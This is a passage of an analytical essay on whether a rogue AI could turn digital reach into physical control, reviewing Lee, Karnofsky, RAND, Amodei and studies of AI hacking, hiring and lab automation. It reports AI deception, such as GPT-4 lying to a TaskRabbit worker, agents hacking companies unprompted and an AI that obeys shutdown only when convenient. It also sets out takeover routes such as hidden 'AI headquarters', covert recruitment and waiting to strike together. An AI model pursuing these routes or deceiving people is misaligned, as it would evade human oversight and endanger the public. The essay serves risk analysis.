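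Lee argues that intelligence isn't enough to take control. He imagines sending a modern human back 100,000 years. Even an expert on modern weapons couldn't dominate a Neanderthal tribe, because he would starve or the Neanderthals would kill him long before he could make a gun. Lee thinks intelligence made humans powerful mainly by letting them build large societies of specialists, who depend on tools that other specialists make. He quotes the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who describes tools ranging from oil refineries to electron microscopes, each of which relies on another layer of tools.

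The comparison somewhat understates a rogue AI's prospects. The time traveler is stuck because nobody has built a refinery yet, but the AI would start in a world that already has refineries, delivery firms, warehouses to rent and plenty of people looking for work. It would be more like a stranger who arrives in a modern city with a laptop and no friends, and who is weak at first but could be rich in ten years.

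Lee's example of a superweapon is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could produce one, he couldn't build it alone, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The Manhattan Project went on to employ tens of thousands of people and spend billions of dollars, and when the first bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman decided how to use them. An AI with an idea for a weapon would need the same sort of help and would run the same risk of losing control of the weapon to its helpers.

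This is a strong example because Szilard helped start an enormous industrial project with a letter, which a program can also write. But he couldn't keep control of the result by letter, and that part of the example is awkward for Lee.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which made many people worry about AI, spends less than three pages on how a takeover would work in practice. One of its two scenarios involves self-replicating biotechnology or nanotechnology. The nanotechnology presumably means microscopic robots that assemble objects atom by atom, an idea from a 1986 book by Eric Drexler. A major scientific review in 2006 concluded that nobody could reliably predict whether such robots were feasible. The closest existing technology is the computer chip, which has some features only a few atoms wide, and a single chip factory costs billions of dollars. Lee infers that the first assemblers,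 if they are possible at all, would also require many engineers, a lot of capital and large laboratories. An AI without a body would struggle to arrange all that, and would struggle even more to keep the project secret and under its own control.

Bostrom responds that the details are unknowable and that a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human could. He may be right, but a skeptic has no way to check this claim.

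### Experiments that thinking can't replace

A superintelligence might need outside help to design a new technology, not just to build it, because many facts about matter are impractical to calculate. In quantum mechanics, a full description of *n* interacting particles, each with two possible states, generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations instead, and these often work very well, but an approximation that suits one material can fail for another, so it has to be tested on the actual material. A large quantum computer would help with some of these calculations, but it would have to be built first.

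Other facts are local. An AI can't work out by thought alone how the machines in a particular factory are wired, or whether a batch of chemicals is pure.

A simple formula shows what this does to the advantage of speed. Suppose a project takes human researchers *W* years of thinking and *E* years of waiting for experiments, one after the other. An AI that thinks *s* times as fast would finish in

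*W*/*s* + *E* years.

If a project takes humans six years of thinking and four years of experiments, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast needs a little over four years instead of ten, and even infinitely fast thinking would not bring the total below four.

However, *E* isn't fixed, because a better scientist wastes fewer experiments and a richer one can run more of them at once. So intelligence can reduce how much contact with the physical world a project needs, but it can't remove the need. The argument also applies only to new technology. A plan that relied on existing weapons, factories and software might need hardly any experiments.

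### What has aged since 2023

Lee's general premises about labor and organisations don't depend on the year, but some of the facts he used to support them do.

Lee wrote in 2023 that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. He expected that to change, perhaps within a few decades, and said that a takeover might then become more plausible. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that software seems to hold robots back more than hardware does. If so, the change could come sooner, because better AI would make existing robots more useful, though someone would still have to manufacture enough of them.

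Lee's evidence on hacking also dates from 2023. He asked a cybersecurity expert for the most important hacks with physical effects in the previous 15 years, and got three: the worm that slowed Iran's nuclear program in 2010, an attack that cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians in 2015, and the ransomware that shut down the Colonial Pipeline in the United States for a few days in 2021. In Ukraine, utility workers bypassed the computers and restored power within hours. Lee wrote that if AI made such attacks 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging, they would still be a nuisance rather than an existential threat.

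People planned all three of those attacks. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies without being told to, so there are now more possible attackers, although none of those agents touched industrial machinery. Lee's multiplication is less reassuring than it looks. A thousand times the damage might be a nuisance if it were spread over many years, but it would be more serious if it all came in one night, because the crews who can run a substation by hand can't be at every substation at once.

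### Three hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, answered much of this a year before Lee wrote it, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. Without assuming superintelligence, he asks whether AI systems that could do anything a remote worker can do would win if they coordinated to overthrow humanity.

He thinks they could, mainly because there would be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky supposes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation that went into training would then keep a copy running for

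10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is 300 million copies working for a year each, which is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and somewhere between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, and their number might soon reach billions. Karnofsky asks his readers to picture a population of that size, made up of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. Most people would find that worrying, even though none of the attackers could set foot on Earth.

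Karnofsky acknowledges that people could hinder the AIs by shutting down the servers. The AIs would therefore need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could safely run computers, do research and build equipment. Human allies could acquire it for them, whether won over by money or promises of good treatment later, or deceived or threatened into helping. The property would officially belong to humans, so the authorities might have trouble noticing anything wrong. Alternatively, AIs might take over a company's own servers and fake the signs of normal work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

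Keeping the number of AIs low might not help much. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" for a world where human-level AI exists but hardly any computers are running it. A single escaped copy could rent or break into some of the others, with few other AIs competing for them.

Karnofsky and Lee both think that power takes property, machines and labor, but Karnofsky argues that a rogue AI without them could buy them. Lee also thinks an AI would need co-conspirators willing to keep a secret from their families for months or years. But as Karnofsky says, most of the people who did the AI's work could be ordinary employees who didn't know who the client was. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers didn't know they were helping to make a bomb. The comparison is limited, though, because a few people at the top did know, and they had a government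 behind them.

Karnofsky is much less convincing on how numerous, rich AIs would become safe from shutdown. He writes that they "would likely be able to find some way" to protect themselves, which is more or less the point in dispute. Until they found it, most of the 300 million copies would be running in buildings that people own and can enter. He also assumes that the AIs would cooperate with each other. Lee expects billions of AIs with all sorts of goals, many of them benevolent. If Lee is right, a rogue group would face opposition from other AIs as well as from people.

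Lee and Karnofsky also disagree less about how quickly AI could take control than about what a slow takeover would imply. In Karnofsky's main scenario, people spread AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and eventually connect it to robots and weapons. That could easily take as long as Lee expects. But AIs that were waiting for a real chance to win would mostly behave well in the meantime, and their growing role would look like a success. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government by themselves and wait for a chance to rise together. There would probably be warning signs, but perhaps not long before the fighting started. Lee concludes that people would have "plenty of time to change course", but they would first have to realise that they were on the wrong course, and a slow takeover doesn't guarantee that.

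### Crime bosses, biolabs and pit mines

Yudkowsky and Soares think people who imagine an AI stuck inside a computer haven't tried hard enough to imagine being the AI. A program with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do, and it can get help with the rest by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking people. *If Anyone Builds It* compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

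The crime bosses show that a person can get a great deal done without being present. They are a weaker answer to Lee, because a boss arrives in prison already leading an organisation whose members know him and fear his friends. Most of these men also stayed in prison, despite their influence outside it. How far an AI could get with money and persuasion is an empirical question, which the next section covers.

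A more direct challenge to Lee concerns the size of the organisation an AI would need. Yudkowsky and Soares find it plausible that a superintelligence would need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology lab. Living things copy themselves, so a biological project could start small and grow without anyone building a factory the size of a town. If so, the atomic bomb is the wrong precedent. But they don't explain in their short answer how the AI would get by with so few experiments. Lee granted, for the sake of argument, that an AI could design a virus able to wipe out humanity, but replied that the AI would then have killed the people who kept its data centers running.

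In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that cared only about computation would still have uses for matter and energy, for instance to make more processors and cool the ones it had. They compare this to mining. Humans have hardly any inborn interest in what lies a hundred meters underground, yet they dig giant pit mines because they want things made of metal.

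They are right about this, and it is a good reason not to expect AI and humans to ignore each other. But it explains why an AI would want physical resources, not how it would get them. If anything, it supports Lee's first premise, because an AI that needs electricity is in a weak position as long as people run the power stations.

### RAND's study of extinction

Killing everyone is a far more demanding physical task than escaping control. In 2025, a team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could do it, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because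 humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove this using three familiar threats.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report, concluded that a nuclear attack by an AI would be cataclysmic but would probably not kill everyone. Even if the AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, it couldn't target everyone directly. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't cover all the usable farmland.

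The team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but very difficult to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves in response.

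Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause human extinction, because people could move, even to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make every year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. An AI would have to evade international monitoring to produce that much.

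From these cases the team derived four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people, since it would have to finish the job after society collapsed

An AI that lacked any of the four abilities would fail. Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible, and that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes shutting down AI development, and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety.

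RAND's results support the claim that the physical world is a barrier to extinction, at least for now. Three of the four requirements are about getting physical work done, and they closely match Lee's premises. But the study covered only three methods, and an advanced AI might use others. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) also reports that an AI could cause considerable devastation short of extinction if people programmed it to and gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

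The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, objects that RAND should have asked whether an AI could take control, rather than whether it could kill everyone. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. Extinction is much harder to cause, since even a disease that kills 99.99% of people may not be enough. But an AI that had taken control could bring about extinction later, by any method and at any speed it chose.

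The objection is correct about killing, but when the Dutch surrendered, German soldiers were already in the country to accept the surrender and punish anyone who ignored it. An AI would need something to do what those soldiers did, whether robots, human followers or a threat it could carry out from a distance. The occupation also ended after five years, and a loss of control that people could reverse in five years wouldn't be permanent.

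### Amodei's warning about the internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei warned of an AI takeover of the internet. It would involve no robots and no laboratory, so it is a good test of what the physical barrier can stop. Amodei considers a swarm of agents about as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. This might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and he expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

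*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security experts were divided. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it has so many different networks and technologies, and said it was more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched". But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, and would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

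Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that a swarm of AI agents needs a model and a lot of computing power, which he calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". (He is not the author of the "physicalism" essay.) An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, because the hijacked devices do the work. If a swarm uses a commercial model, the company can watch it and cut it off, and if it uses an open-source model, somebody has to pay for the computers.

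The need for computing power does limit a swarm of AI agents, but perhaps less than he suggests. A swarm that is good at breaking into computers might steal its computing power. It also wouldn't need to run a large model on every hijacked router and webcam, because a few thousand agents in data centers could direct millions of simple devices, as human criminals do now. That arrangement would use less computing power, but it would also leave defenders fewer important machines to find.

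If Amodei's warning came true, it would show that the physical world doesn't prevent loss of control. The botnet would need only enough computers that nobody could ever get rid of it, not the whole internet. In principle people could unplug every infected machine, but they would have to know which ones were infected, and many would belong to hospitals and banks that depend on them. It therefore matters more that the botnet is "persistent" than that it covers the "entire" internet, and Amodei gave few details of how it would survive a determined effort to remove it.

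The same swarm would be very far from causing extinction or disempowerment. It might not aim to kill anyone, and it would rely on people to generate its electricity and repair its cables. People would still own the land, grow the food and command the armies, although they would do all of this much less well without a working internet.

The physical world would slow the swarm in only part of this scenario. Software can spread very fast. Sabin notes that researchers at the company Calif have already used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. While the software is spreading, the physical world mostly slows the defenders, who may have to visit machines, replace parts and restore systems by hand. The decades of delay that Timothy Lee expects would come later, while the swarm tried to use its control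 of computers to gain control of mines, factories and power stations. People would probably have years to respond, but they would have to organise the response on computers that the swarm might still control.

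## How can software act through people, laboratories and connected machinery?

Even a swarm that took over the internet would need something outside the computers to turn a valve or carry a box. It could do this without robots, through existing networked machinery, people, or laboratories that take orders online. Businesses use all three every day, so we know they work, but it is unclear how much a misaligned AI could do with them before somebody stopped it.

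### How a command becomes a movement

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. Farrow (2026), in *Huntsville Center expertise identifies, prioritizes operational technology risks*, lists everyday examples such as heating systems, fire alarms and medical equipment. Waterworks, factories and power grids also use it.

Much connected machinery runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small, rugged computers wired to sensors and motors. A PLC repeats a loop many times a second: it reads the sensors, runs a short program and sets its outputs. At a water tower, the program might start a pump whenever the water falls below a certain level. Staff in a control room watch the readings and can override the program. When an operator at a power company clicks on a circuit breaker to open it, a message travels to a controller at the substation, which releases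 a spring that pulls the breaker's contacts apart and cuts power to a neighborhood.

Engineers designed many industrial controllers for closed networks where every message came from a colleague, so those controllers obey any properly formatted command without checking whether a person sent it. An AI with the right access to such a network could open a circuit breaker just as a human operator does.

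*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a decades-old safety engineering method to AI. The method treats a system as a loop in which a controller sends commands, a process responds, and sensors report back. The controller keeps a "process model", its picture of what the process is doing. A command can be unsafe because it is missing when needed, given when not needed, given at the wrong time, or applied for the wrong length of time. For example, a pump that adds chlorine to drinking water could fail to start, start when it isn't needed, start too late or run too long. A false process model is just as dangerous, because an operator who thinks all is well has no reason to step in.

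Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz until many of them broke, while it showed the staff recordings of normal readings. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. But its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and, by most accounts, the resources of two governments. Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

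The attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 was cruder. Months earlier, hackers had used infected email attachments to enter the office networks of three electricity companies. During the attack, they took over control-room computers and opened breakers at about 30 substations while operators watched their own cursors move across the screen. The hackers also wiped computers and flooded a call center with fake calls. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours, but the companies had to run parts of the grid manually for months.

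That recovery depended on crews who still knew how to do the job, so passive loss of control could make an active attack much harder to undo.

### From simulated plants to real equipment

According to experts cited in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), the special expertise needed to attack industrial plants used to deter hackers. They think AI is removing that obstacle, while also giving defenders new tools.

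The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial plant that an attacker must get through in seven steps. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that AISI's tests in the spring of 2026 had no active defenders, no security monitoring and no penalty for setting off alarms. Success in these tests shows some skill, but nobody knows how well a model would do against a defended system.

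AISI has since built harder tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, although AISI had planted no route for them to find. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Despite its name, Zero Energy has no industrial machinery. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes it as a "hardened simulated enterprise network". The test is still relevant to attacks on machinery because the hackers in Ukraine reached the breakers through the office network.

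The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI agents on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when blocked, and took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial controls. This is the best evidence so far that an AI can find its way through an unfamiliar industrial system and move equipment. But the perfect score also means that the scenarios were too easy to show where the agents would fail. A real plant has decades of undocumented wiring, and night-shift staff who may notice a pump starting by itself.

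Results on planning are more mixed. The security company Frenos gave 10 models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan an attack without carrying it out. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Yet three models that Frenos considered frontier models scored only 17.9% to 31.9%, below the 36.2% of the best foreign model with downloadable weights. Frenos didn't name any of the models, so outsiders can't tell why. Frenos also sells protection against such attacks, though its researchers used a fairly simple setup and think a better one would have raised the scores. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that, in separate tests, Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against PLCs that water utilities use.

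### AI in a real campaign

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that hackers were using AI against real industrial controllers. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes how they search the internet for poorly protected controllers and use AI to write scripts that get into them. The hackers disguise these scripts, which can read and write to a controller's memory, as ordinary monitoring tools. Their targets include energy, water, chemical and food companies.

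The agencies think the hackers are exploring these systems and preparing to disrupt them later. They don't report that the scripts have caused any physical damage, and people chose the targets, so this is misuse, not an AI escaping control. The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" for an attack. Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, expects the rest of an attack to take little effort after the exploration. He told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, that it could end with "a physical process running in a state nobody in the control room can see".

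Hackers attacked over 100 American water systems in July 2026, and some systems had to run their equipment by hand or tell customers to boil their water, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. The hackers apparently had little help from AI. Reports suggest an Iranian group was responsible, though this is uncertain.

The United States has 152,000 public water systems, which often lack defenses, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. The hundred that came under attack are fewer than one in a thousand. An attacker who wanted all of them would face thousands of different arrangements of pumps and software, and this variety has probably protected people more than good security has. It protects them less if an AI can learn each system in minutes and copy itself to work on many at once. Shared equipment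 also helps the attacker, because a flaw in one popular controller exists wherever that controller is used.

No known AI agent has attacked industrial machinery on its own initiative, but one could do damage by accident. Sabin notes that unexpected traffic can disrupt industrial systems, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. The Anthropic research model that scanned about 9,000 targets during a test was looking for a fictional company. If one of those targets had been a fragile pump controller, the scan might have stopped the pump without the model detecting it.

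### When the owner has already put AI in the loop

An AI wouldn't have to break into a waterworks that had given it a job. Barrett and colleagues distinguish several arrangements of people, AI and machinery, and each would give the AI a different kind of influence over the water:

- A person controls a process that contains an AI, such as a program that forecasts how much water the town will need.
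- An automatic controller contains the AI, which sets the pumps itself.
- A person controls the process with an AI's advice.
- Several control loops interact, for example when managers and regulators oversee the operator, or when a neighboring power company's AI affects the supply of electricity.

An AI that only advises the operator of a set of pumps could have nearly as much influence as one that runs them, because the operator acts on the information it provides. Stuxnet had to play back recorded readings to deceive the staff at Natanz, whereas an adviser that had pursued the wrong goal since its training could deceive an operator just by leaving something out.

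Barrett and colleagues analyze only the simplest arrangement, in which a person controls a process that contains an AI. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that monitors chats, and they leave AI controllers for later research. But one of their scenarios, in which a misaligned AI obeys the off switch only when that suits its goals, would also apply to a waterworks. They also expect differences in speed to cause trouble, because a person may send the right command too late. And an accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended, so it doesn't require a misaligned AI.

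### Hiring people

A program can get a person to do physical work as any distant customer would, by sending a message and a payment. In 2023, testers at the organisation that became METR had GPT-4 ask a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 falsely replied that it had a vision impairment, and this was enough to get the worker to solve the puzzle. The testers had to operate the website for GPT-4, so it was less independent than accounts of the test usually suggest. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when people ask.

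Since then AI agents have run small businesses. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude managed a shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and asked people from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, to fill the shelves. It lost money, partly because customers kept talking it into discounts. Newer models did better, and in December 2025 Anthropic reported that the shop was mostly profitable. That month, journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded the AI running their newsroom's vending machine to give everything away.

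In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent named Luna a shop in San Francisco to run. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, invites AI agents to book people directly for errands and other tasks in the physical world.

These agents had people to sign the lease and open the bank account. Claude Mythos 5 had no such help during its test, and it failed when it tried to pay for a phone number. Money and legal identity are therefore the main limits on hiring at present, more than any reluctance among workers. An AI that could steal money, or earn it in cryptocurrency, would overcome part of these limits, and if it also had one human partner willing to sign documents, it would overcome nearly all of them.

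### Persuasion and loyalty

AI systems are already very good at open persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people often tell a researcher that they agree with something but don't act on it.

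Secret persuasion has worked much less well than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. This is evidence against the idea that AI could change a population's views without anyone noticing. It doesn't rule out stronger kinds of manipulation, because the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up and may have had few chances to argue.

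Neither experiment tested the lasting, secret loyalty that Timothy B. Lee thinks a rogue AI would need from its helpers. Giving to charity takes a few minutes, and the donor doesn't have to keep it secret.

An AI could try to make up for a low success rate by approaching a great many people, but then it would also create a great many witnesses. Suppose that 1% of the people it approaches would join a secret plot and another 1% would report it. If it approaches *N* people, it can expect 0.01*N* recruits, and the probability that nobody reports it is

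0.99ᴺ.

If an AI approached 300 people, it would get about three recruits, and there would be only about a 5% chance that nobody reported it. These figures are invented, and an AI that had read someone's private messages for a year could choose its recruits far more carefully. The authorities might also ignore the reports, since strange messages are common. Still, it is hard to recruit on a large scale in secret.

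People can become loyal to an AI. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. There is no sign that GPT-4o planned this, but the protests kept it available for longer. Users showed their loyalty openly, though, and OpenAI still retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

A more serious problem for Lee is that much physical work doesn't require loyalty. In 2024 the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, used the messaging app Telegram to recruit a British man named Dylan Earl, who arranged for others to burn down a warehouse in London that held supplies for Ukraine. Some of the people involved did it for money. No AI took part, but a program could do everything Wagner did from a distance. The police caught Earl and a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison, but only after the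 warehouse had burned.

Lee is probably right that an AI would struggle to assemble a secret army. Karnofsky suggested that it could instead use workers who don't know who the client is. The weak point of this plan would be the few people who had to see how the jobs fitted together, but the AI could do that part itself. It would find it harder to hire someone to guard a building against the police, because the guard would quickly learn what sort of job it was.

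### Laboratories that take orders

A customer of a cloud laboratory sends written instructions for an experiment, automated instruments and technicians carry it out, and the customer gets the data back. Universities and drug companies use these laboratories to avoid buying every machine themselves. Other companies make DNA to order and mail it.

An AI can already write the instructions that an automated laboratory carries out. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported in February 2026 that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. GPT-5 designed experiments, read the results and designed the next round. In six rounds it tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40%. People still had to prepare the supplies and load the machines. Each reaction took as long as ever, but running thousands of them in parallel reduced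 the time the AI had to wait for results.

This was a harmless task in a cooperative laboratory. The assistants that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine in a biology lab would have to do delicate work by hand. There is now some evidence on how much an AI can help with such work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that chance easily explains. Laboratory work depends on a lot of knowledge that people pick up by practice, such as what healthy cells look like or how firmly to shake a tube, and written answers are a poor substitute for in-person guidance.

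In the trial, the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit, so the trial doesn't show that AI was useless. The models were also more than a year old by December 2026, and a rogue AI with money would surely prefer to hire trained biologists. The trial is most useful as evidence against the idea that a chatbot could turn anyone into a competent laboratory worker in 2025.

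AI companies rate their models on a related danger, that people might use them to make weapons. Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that could help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for novel kinds. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. OpenAI first rated one of its systems "High" for biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, and called the rating a precaution.

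These ratings measure a model's knowledge and its ability to explain it, not the probability of an attack. They are very weak evidence of whether a misaligned AI could get a laboratory to follow its instructions. The laboratory's staff might ask what the work was for, and many DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, although not every country requires them to.

Safeguards on the specialized AI tools that biologists use may be another obstacle. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models works, but that further training may undo the effect. It also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools won't achieve much.

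### How the routes compare

The table gives a rough comparison for AI systems like those of late 2026. The judgments rest on a small number of cases.

| | Connected machinery | People | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes once inside the network, though past attackers prepared for months | Hours for an errand, months for a project | Days to months |
| Scale | Wide where many sites share a controller, narrow where each site is different | As wide as the AI's money and credit allow | Narrow, because suitable facilities and skilled staff are scarce |
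| Visibility | Obvious when the lights go out, unless false readings hide the damage | Each job can look ordinary, but every worker is a possible witness | Staff and suppliers see the orders and keep records |
| Reversibility | Often hours by hand, much longer if machines break | People can quit or confess, but a burned building stays burned | Easy to halt beforehand, perhaps impossible to undo after something that copies itself gets out |

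Software can act fastest through connected machinery, and the damage is usually the easiest to recover from. Laboratories are the slowest route, which gives people the most time to notice, but the consequences are the worst if nobody does. Early detection is therefore much more valuable for a biological threat than for a power cut, where a good repair crew can make up for a late warning.

Hiring people is the most flexible way for software to act physically, since a person can go almost anywhere and deal with unexpected problems. It also helps software act through laboratories and connected machinery, because somebody has to load the laboratory's machines, and a worker with a key can reach equipment that isn't connected to the internet. An AI that was poor at persuasion would therefore be less able to act in any of these three ways.

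Nearly all of this evidence concerns sabotage or single tasks. An attacker can open a breaker with one command, but keeping a grid running takes thousands of correct decisions a day, along with fuel, spare parts and repair crews. The hackers in Ukraine turned off the power for an evening but never came close to running the electricity companies.

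## Could AI keep itself running without people?

At the end of 2026, AI could not keep itself running without people. If everyone suddenly died, most of the world's AI systems would probably stop within days, as power stations shut down and backup generators ran out of diesel. An AI that aimed to keep running would therefore have a strong reason not to kill the people who look after its machines, as Timothy B. Lee argued.

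The point holds only until AI reaches self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to keep their power, chips and data centers running without human labor. How long that takes depends mostly on robots, which are improving quickly but still can't do most repair work.

### What one server needs

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common machine for AI in 2024, draws up to about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight American homes. Operators keep electricity supply equal to demand, workers bring fuel to the power stations, and line crews repair storm damage. If the grid fails, a data center switches to diesel generators, which often have only a day or two of fuel on site. Solar panels and batteries need much less attention, but people have to install them.

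Nearly all that electricity turns into heat. Fans, pumps and chillers carry it away, and if they stop, the chips slow down and then switch themselves off within minutes. Technicians change the filters, fix the leaks and treat the water.

Parts also fail often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips or their memory caused nearly half of them. At that rate, about 8% of the chips would develop a fault each year. If every fault permanently disabled a chip and nobody replaced any, half the chips would be gone in a little over eight years. This estimate is too pessimistic about the chips, since many faults need only a restart, but one broken cooling pump can stop a whole row of working chips.

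New chips are the hardest thing for AI to obtain without people. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and it prints their finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries, and engineers spend months installing it and years maintaining it.

To keep its servers running, an AI that lost all its human workers would have to take over cooling within minutes, fuel supply within days and chip production within years. It would need to keep the pumps and power going from the start, but with a warehouse of spare parts it might have several years to work out the rest, including how to make new chips. Self-sufficiency in this minimal sense requires much less than running the world economy, though it still takes a lot of physical work.

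### Five million robot arms

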